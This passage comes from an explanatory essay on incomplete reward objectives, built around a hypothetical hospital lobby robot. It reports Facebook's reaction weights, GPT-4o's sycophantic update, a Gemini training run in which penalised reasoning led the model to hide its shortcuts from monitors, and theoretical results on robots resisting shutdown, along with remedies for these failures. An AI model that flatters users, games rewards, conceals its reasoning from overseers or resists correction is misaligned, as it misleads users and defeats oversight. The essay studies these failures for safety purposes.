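| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook employees disagreed about these numbers. One warned early on that favouring controversial posts could bring in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and other low-quality posts, and a proposal to lower their value began to circulate. Some staff defended anger as a core human emotion that could matter to protests against corrupt governments. The company dropped the proposal at the last minute because it preferred to treat all emotions the same. Zuckerberg had encouraged users to click "angry" to show they disliked something, although this made the feed show them more of it.

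After Facebook set the weight on anger reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook had therefore tolerated the harm for years with no measurable gain in activity. This is stronger evidence than the parties' complaints, because the company changed a weight and measured the result. However, it does not isolate the effect of the anger weight, because Facebook made other changes in the same round. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes.

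The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes the importance of anger in the old formula, because people clicked "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The weekly totals cited by Merrill and Oremus support this, with 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. At five points each, the "love" reactions would have contributed 55 billion points a week and the angry ones about 2 billion. But the formula ranked individual posts, and angry reactions cluster on particular ones. A post with 1,000 likes and 2,000 angry reactions would have scored 11,000 points and outranked a post with 10,000 likes.

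Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. His response is reasonable, but it does not answer the narrower finding that the formula spread more of the material Facebook's own researchers considered harmful.

The company was slower to give up other parts of the formula. One term raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. Staff also proposed a wider change. An internal Facebook document gives a practical reason for it, which is that the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries at high risk. Zuckerberg was open to a test but,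 according to an internal memo, would not launch the change if it materially reduced the interaction score. Facebook had introduced that score to represent people's well-being, but the company was now protecting it for its own sake.

Facebook's penalties for harmful posts were sometimes too weak to matter because post scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but some reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which was enough to bury most posts, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million.

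A lobby robot with a badly chosen weight would also cause trouble. If the engineers gave it 5 points for every conversation, it might learn to give confusing answers that lead to more questions. But unlike publishers and political parties on Facebook, most visitors would probably have no reason to change their behaviour to suit the robot's scoring. The engineers could also correct the weight without upsetting anyone whose income depended on it.

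### A new reward for ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to the reward.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

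Nobody had to lower the weight on the old signal for this to happen, as the lobby robot example shows. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 for each visitor served and −2 for each discomfort event, which makes Cautious the best policy. The engineers consider adding a bonus of 0.4 for a thumbs-up and another of 0.4 for a fast answer. For simplicity, assume every visitor served earns the robot both bonuses.

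| Reward | Cautious | Brisk |
|---|---|---|
| Original | **16** | 4 |
| With either bonus alone | **24** | 20 |
| With both bonuses | 32 | **36** |

When either bonus is tested alone, the robot still behaves cautiously and passes. With both bonuses, it switches to Brisk, although each discomfort event still deducts 2 points. The bonuses raise the value of serving someone from 1 point to 1.8, so one event now offsets about 1.1 served visitors instead of 2.

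Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which often tests minor adjustments independently and then combines them. The April update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

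OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so the trial probably shared the reward's bias towards agreeable answers. The SocNavGym researchers similarly scored a robot with the network that had trained it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the ratings were positive.

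By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the ratings look good.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The two accounts are compatible, since a thumbs-up records how someone immediately feels about an answer, not whether following it turned out well. But neither account includes an experiment that removes only the new reward, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

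This kind of failure seems quite likely in a hospital. Engineers add features to a robot over several years, and a request for a satisfaction score or faster answers would not look like a decision about discomfort. Most of the visitors the robot served would also rate it well, and the ratings would not include the people it startled on the way to them.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

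In October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), about its work on a new language model. Like many recent models, Gemini writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers can read this reasoning for signs that a model is earning a high score without doing the task properly. They may penalise such shortcuts in the finished answer, but in one Google training run the penalty also covered the written reasoning.

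The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

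Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total grew by the same 26%.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. That is much less than the 61% fall in telltale words, perhaps because the model still mentioned many shortcuts but used fewer of those words. Someone who tracked only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it was growing.

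A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, which may lower its score on the task, or by no longer writing about them, which leaves its score unchanged. Training favours the second option, even if the model has no intention to deceive, because it reinforces whatever kinds of text came before higher rewards.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the part of training that assigned penalties. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison is weaker evidence about why the shortcuts themselves increased, because training on a flawed reward can encourage shortcuts even without the penalty. The affected run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the same penalty might have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere.

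### Discomfort that goes unrecorded

The Gemini result is the most worrying of the four for a robot that minimises *recorded* discomfort. Suppose visitors can report an upsetting encounter by pressing a button on the lobby robot's screen, and each press lowers the reward. Finding the button takes a few seconds, so if the robot happens to leave quickly after startling someone, it collects fewer reports, and training will encourage it to do the same again. It might begin with 18 discomfort events and 12 reports an hour and end with 22 events and 5 reports. The manager's chart would show discomfort falling by 58%, although the robot was upsetting more people.

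The same thing could happen without a button. If the robot's sensor for close passes covers only the area in front of it, the robot can record fewer by turning away from people at the last moment. A visitor would probably find this no more comfortable, and the robot might be more likely to bump into someone it had stopped tracking.

Both examples require a robot that learns from a record it can influence. A robot with a fixed list of permitted paths could not discover either trick, and neither could one that learned entirely in a simulator that counted every discomfort event, reported or not. The danger would return if the hospital later kept training the robot on reports from the real lobby. Even if the robot never learns, the chart could be misleading if engineers kept adjusting the robot's settings until the reports went down.

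## Correcting an incomplete objective

Engineers can add something missing from the lobby robot's objective if they know about it, but an omission nobody has noticed is harder to deal with. Some remedies help designers find faults before the robot starts work, and others make the robot more cautious about its objective. Monitoring may catch faults that both miss.

### Changing the objective to see what happens

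The easiest check is to vary the objective's weights and definitions and see which policy comes out best. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that researchers should treat this *sensitivity analysis* as a main result. If small changes produce a different kind of policy, Zhao says, the researchers have found a fault in the specification, not the best policy.

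Suppose the lobby engineers have chosen a weight of 3 per discomfort event. Suppose also that 5 of Brisk's 18 events, 4 of Moderate's 10 and 1 of Cautious's 2 happen to people the robot is helping, and the rest to bystanders. The table shows each policy's score under four versions of the problem.

| Version | Idle | Cautious | Moderate | Brisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 3, everyone's discomfort | 0 | **14** | −4 | −14 |
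| Weight of 8, everyone's discomfort | 0 | **4** | −54 | −104 |
| Weight of 3, only users' discomfort | 0 | 17 | 14 | **25** |
| Weight of 3, four times as many events | **0** | −4 | −94 | −176 |

Leaving bystanders out changes the robot from cautious to brisk, while the exact weight hardly matters here. The manager should decide openly whether to count bystanders, before an engineer's choice of where to point a sensor settles the question. The last row is the crowded lobby described earlier, where the robot parks.

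Zhao also recommends silent trials, in which the software makes its choices without acting on them. The engineers could run Brisk's software on a robot that follows Cautious and see where Brisk would have driven it. However, this would not show how visitors would have reacted.

Zhao warns against expressing absolute prohibitions only as large penalties, because the robot can still violate them when the gain outweighs the penalty. Suppose a robot earns one point for each visitor it helps and loses 50 points for driving through a treatment area. The penalty keeps it out as long as the shortcut lets it help at most 30 more visitors, but fails if a new clinic opens and the shortcut lets it help 60 more. A barrier in the navigation software would keep the robot out in both cases.

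Zhao's advice comes from a review of published research, not from a trial of whether hospitals that follow it have fewer failures. Like questions about preferences, the check covers only the measures somebody has listed, so it would not reveal that privacy is missing.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers test a reward in a few settings, and the robot may then meet others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designers want, and interpret it in light of the settings they had in mind. Their method starts with a list of candidate true rewards. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour where they expect the robot to work:

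P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the expected setting, and β is how skilled the robot assumes the designers to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate.

Suppose the lobby engineers could have written a weight of 1, 2 or 12 on discomfort events, which would have produced Brisk, Cautious or Idle respectively, and that they wrote 2. The robot initially assigns each of the three an equal probability of being the true weight. If the true weight were 1, writing 2 would be a mistake because Brisk would be worth 22 and Cautious only 18. With β at 0.5, the engineers would make that mistake about 12% of the time. They would also write 2 about 12% of the time if the true weight were 12, and more than 99% of the time if it were 2. The robot therefore gives the written weight a probability of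 about 81% and the other two about 10% each.

Now the hospital sends the robot to a ward at night, where patients are asleep. The reward has no term for waking people, which amounts to a weight of zero. Nobody sleeps in the lobby, so any weight on waking people would have produced the same behaviour there, and the zero is therefore not evidence of what the engineers want on the ward.

Suppose the robot considers three possibilities equally likely: waking a patient subtracts 5 points, makes no difference, or adds 5 points because the patient needs medicine.

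| Behaviour on the ward | Patients served | Patients woken | Score as written | Average over candidates | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks at each bed | 6 | 4 | **6** | **6** | −14 |
| Uses only its screen | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| Waits in the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the candidate rewards gives the same answer as the written reward, so a robot that averages gains nothing from its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst candidate. On the ward, a robot that plans this way would use the screen.

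"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The designer's reward covered only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to recognize unfamiliar ground from raw sensor readings. The task was much harder when software first sorted each square into one of the known types, because it classified some lava as the target. Similarly, hospital software that labels everyone "standing" or "seated" could keep a robot from recognizing that a sleeping patient is an unfamiliar case.

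Planning for the worst candidate objective also makes the robot avoid good surprises, so on the ward it would never wake anyone for medicine. The robot's choice also depends on which behaviour is scored as zero. If the engineers scored each behaviour by its difference from speaking at each bed, the screen would score −23 in its worst case and speaking would always score 0, so the robot would speak. In the lava tests, the best baseline was typical behaviour in the training setting. In the lobby, typical behaviour wakes nobody, and the table uses that as its zero.

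Engineers who know about the ward beforehand can write a separate reward for it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards written for individual settings into one, again treating each as evidence of the intended objective. This was less work for designers than writing a single reward to cover all the settings, and it produced better behaviour.

### Robots that ask

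The robot on the ward could also ask the night nurse. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows at first. The robot learns about the reward while it works, from what the person does, says and corrects, whereas the preference queries described earlier come before training.

The robot should ask the nurse if it expects the answer to improve its score by more than the interruption lowers it. Suppose the robot thinks that waking patients is equally likely to be harmless or to lose 5 points per patient. Speaking at each bed then scores either 6 or −14, an average of −4. Without asking, the robot should therefore use its screen, which scores 3. If it asks first, it can speak when waking is harmless and use the screen otherwise, which averages 4.5. The answer adds 1.5 points on average, so the robot should ask only if interrupting the nurse subtracts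 less than that.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model assistant a calculation of this kind. In simulated cooking tasks, a language model played a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

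Ordinary language models often don't ask for clarification. In the same study, they generally asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), a model has to work out which piece its partner means. When given images of the pieces, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns and the newer GPT-5.5 in 6.2%. Some turns probably needed no question, so a low rate is not always a fault.

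In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested assistance games with simulated and real players in an environment based on the video game Minecraft. They trained an assistant to help build houses without seeing the plans. A simulated player needed 179 actions with its help and 245 alone. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. After a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would remove others like them.

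Training such an assistant requires an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues based theirs on 18 building sessions by five people who all wanted to finish a house, but hospital visitors vary much more. The basic game also includes only one person, so a robot that learns from the visitor in front of it may learn nothing about the receptionist it is blocking.

### When the robot cannot be corrected

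The main objection to assistance games is that the true objective may not be among those the robot considers possible. In theory, a robot that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off, because the instruction to shut down is evidence that it was doing something wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the robot's model of rewards can remove its incentive to obey.

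In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error, which makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54. A robot with this error always prefers the risky action, whatever the person tells it. In 5% of all cases, it takes the risky action despite an order to shut down, and loses 50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

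A hard-coded stop raises the best average to 0.9, because the person can ask for the safe action and switch off any robot that does something else. But the faulty version of the robot will avoid situations in which the stop works if it can.

A robot can be impossible to correct even without a bug. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. For the first shape, the only sensible next move is to put a block at the side. For the second, a block at the side and a block on top are equally sensible. If the robot gives the first shape a probability of b and the person puts a block at the side, the probability rises to

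2b / (1 + b)

A robot that starts at 30% therefore rises to only 46% and completes the wrong shape. The same happens whenever it starts below one third, and the person has no better move.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side indicates the first shape. They prove that this assumption resolves the uncertainty in one step for a certain class of problems. The robot may learn less from visitors who don't think about what it might infer from their movements.

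Deferring to people can also lead to worse decisions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which one the code works on. In this situation, the assistant can sometimes do best by running the code without waiting for approval, even if the person is perfectly rational. A hospital would probably accept some worse decisions in return for a stop button that always works.

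*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of problems, no single reward can meet five standard conditions for accepting shutdown and correction. It proposes separate safety rewards that rank strictly above the task reward. For the lobby robot, the engineers could install a button that cuts power to the wheels regardless of what the software has learned.

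### Penalising changes to the surroundings

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of freezing everything the objective leaves out would require a list of those things. An *impact penalty* tries to manage without one by charging the robot for change in general:

score = task reward − λ × (change from a baseline)

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures change by how many situations have become harder or impossible to reach. The robot is penalized for breaking a vase because it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is intact. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead measures how much the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals has increased or decreased.

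The difficulty lies in choosing the baseline. Each of the usual choices would create a bad incentive in the lobby.

| Baseline | Possible result in the lobby |
|---|---|
| The lobby as it was at opening time | Visitors move the chairs, and the robot gains by moving them back |
| The lobby as it would be if the robot had never acted | The robot catches a falling vase, collects a reward, then gains by breaking it |
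| The lobby after one step of doing nothing | The robot lets a heavy door swing shut on a wheelchair user at no charge |

The vase example comes from the 2019 paper, which uses the third baseline to avoid the problem it illustrates. That baseline never penalizes doing nothing, even when doing nothing causes harm. The 2018 paper acknowledges this and notes that it is hard to write a better definition of inaction that works for all tasks. Its method also needs a simulator and compares every pair of possible situations, which would not be feasible for a crowded lobby. The paper suggests giving some situations more weight than others, but then someone has to choose the weights.

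An impact penalty can also miss changes that the robot's model of the world does not represent. If a robot says "oncology" in front of strangers, nobody can take the word back. But if its model contains only positions and objects, the model records no change and the penalty is zero.

For routine tasks, designers can list the permitted changes and count everything else as a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for language-model agents in simulated office work. Several models completed most of their tasks but differed sharply in how often they made unauthorized changes, a difference that a single success score would have hidden. Counting side effects helps a buyer choose between models, but it does not prevent the side effects.

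### Choosing at random among the better options

A *quantiliser* keeps the objective and limits how hard the robot optimises it. It ranks a collection of ordinary actions, such as things people have done in the same job, by the objective, then picks one at random from a top share of them. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the guarantee. If the robot picks from the top 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the robot picked from the whole collection, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely.

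Suppose staff steer the lobby robot by remote control for a month, and 1% of their encounters reveal a patient's destination to strangers. If saying the destination aloud is quicker, a robot that fully optimises speed may do so every time. A quantiliser that picks from the fastest 10% of the staff's encounters will do so at most 10% of the time. If it picks from the fastest 1%, the limit rises to 100%, which offers no protection.

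The guarantee also weakens if the robot makes many choices in a row. If it picks from the top half at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. The engineers would do better to apply the method to whole encounters instead of single steps. They would also need to trust the original collection, because if the staff revealed destinations in half of their encounters, even choosing from the top 50% would offer no protection.

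Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. The quantilisers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its reward measured how far it leaned. The fully optimised version leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers did better than full optimisation in all three tasks. In the hopping task, one of them also clearly beat a system that imitated all the demonstrations, but in the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than that system. Much of their advantage over full optimisation may therefore have come from copying people.

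Language models offer a related test, because developers often generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item most. As the number of answers grows, scoring errors account for more of the winning answer's score. The paper proves that, under common conditions, as selection becomes stricter, true quality either only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, designers can look for the peak, or pick each answer with a probability that rises with its score. In the paper's experiments, tuning the selection in this way did better than always keeping the top answer. But finding the peak requires reliable measurements of true quality, which designers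 with an incomplete objective may not have.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it makes a system perform worse at everything. This objection matters less in the lobby, where a robot that works about as well as a good human operator might satisfy the manager.

### Thresholds and diminishing returns

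Designers can also change how much each extra unit of an objective is worth. With a safety threshold, the robot improves safety to a set level before turning to its task. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, prefer a curve that gives diminishing returns for gains and increasingly severe penalties for losses. In BreakableBottles, a small test problem, an agent with such a curve found a solution faster than one with a threshold.

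One function with this shape is

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

The function f caps the value of a gain at 1 but puts no limit on a loss. Suppose the engineers count service in units of 20 visitors and discomfort in units of 10 events, apply f to each and add the results. Cautious scores 0.41, Moderate −0.99 and Brisk −4.18. When the lobby fills up and every policy causes four times as many events, Cautious falls to −0.59 and the robot parks. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and suggest it may be a good time to ask a person. They also list how to choose the units and zero point for each objective as unsolved problems.

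A reader of their article objected that the result is still a single objective with a more complicated formula. The reader did see advantages in keeping the objectives separate, because people can then inspect each score and change how the system combines the scores while it runs.

Diminishing returns do little to protect an interest that the objective omits. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, any gain in a listed attribute, however small, is enough reason to sacrifice an unlisted one. Capping the reward can protect the omitted interest more. If the robot gains nothing from serving more than 25 visitors an hour, it has no reason to speak a destination aloud to reach a 26th, though it still has a reason to do so for the first 25.

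### Monitoring after deployment

The hospital also needs to check how the working robot affects people, using some measures that are not part of its reward. In the earlier example with a report button, discomfort rose from 18 to 22 events an hour while reports fell from 12 to 5. If the events are independent, we calculate that an observer who counted them for 20 hours before the change and 20 hours after it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

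Such a measure stays useful only if nobody optimises it. If the engineers adjust the robot every month until the observer's count improves, the count becomes part of the objective, even though it never enters the software. They could avoid this by reserving some measures for checking only.

Zhao recommends tracking what a system does, its results for different groups, how often staff override it and whether the quality of its data has changed. A substantial shift should lead to a review, a return to an earlier version or a new trial. In the lobby, the hospital could track where the robot waits and how often slow visitors get help. The hospital could also count the questions that reach the receptionists, to see whether the robot is leaving its difficult work to them.

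Even one complaint can reveal an interest that nobody thought to measure, especially when it comes from someone who never chose to use the robot. Emily Ackerman was not a customer of the delivery robot that blocked her way, and her public complaint led the University of Pittsburgh to pause its trial. A report button on the robot's screen would not have helped her while she was stuck in the road, so the hospital should also take complaints by phone and at the front desk, and ask cleaners and receptionists directly. The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, because some groups complain less than others.

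Someone must then have the authority to act. Zhao asks researchers to report who is responsible for approving a system and who may intervene. In the lobby, this could be a named member of staff who can stop the robot the same day, restore an earlier version and change the objective. The theoretical remedy of updating a proxy at intervals also depends on this authority.

Zhao recommends these measures but reports no trial of them, so the best evidence for them comes from cases where they were missing. Facebook's data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation by 2019, but the company kept rewarding those reactions until September 2020. A hospital could cause a similar delay if it judged the person in charge of the robot by the number of visitors served.
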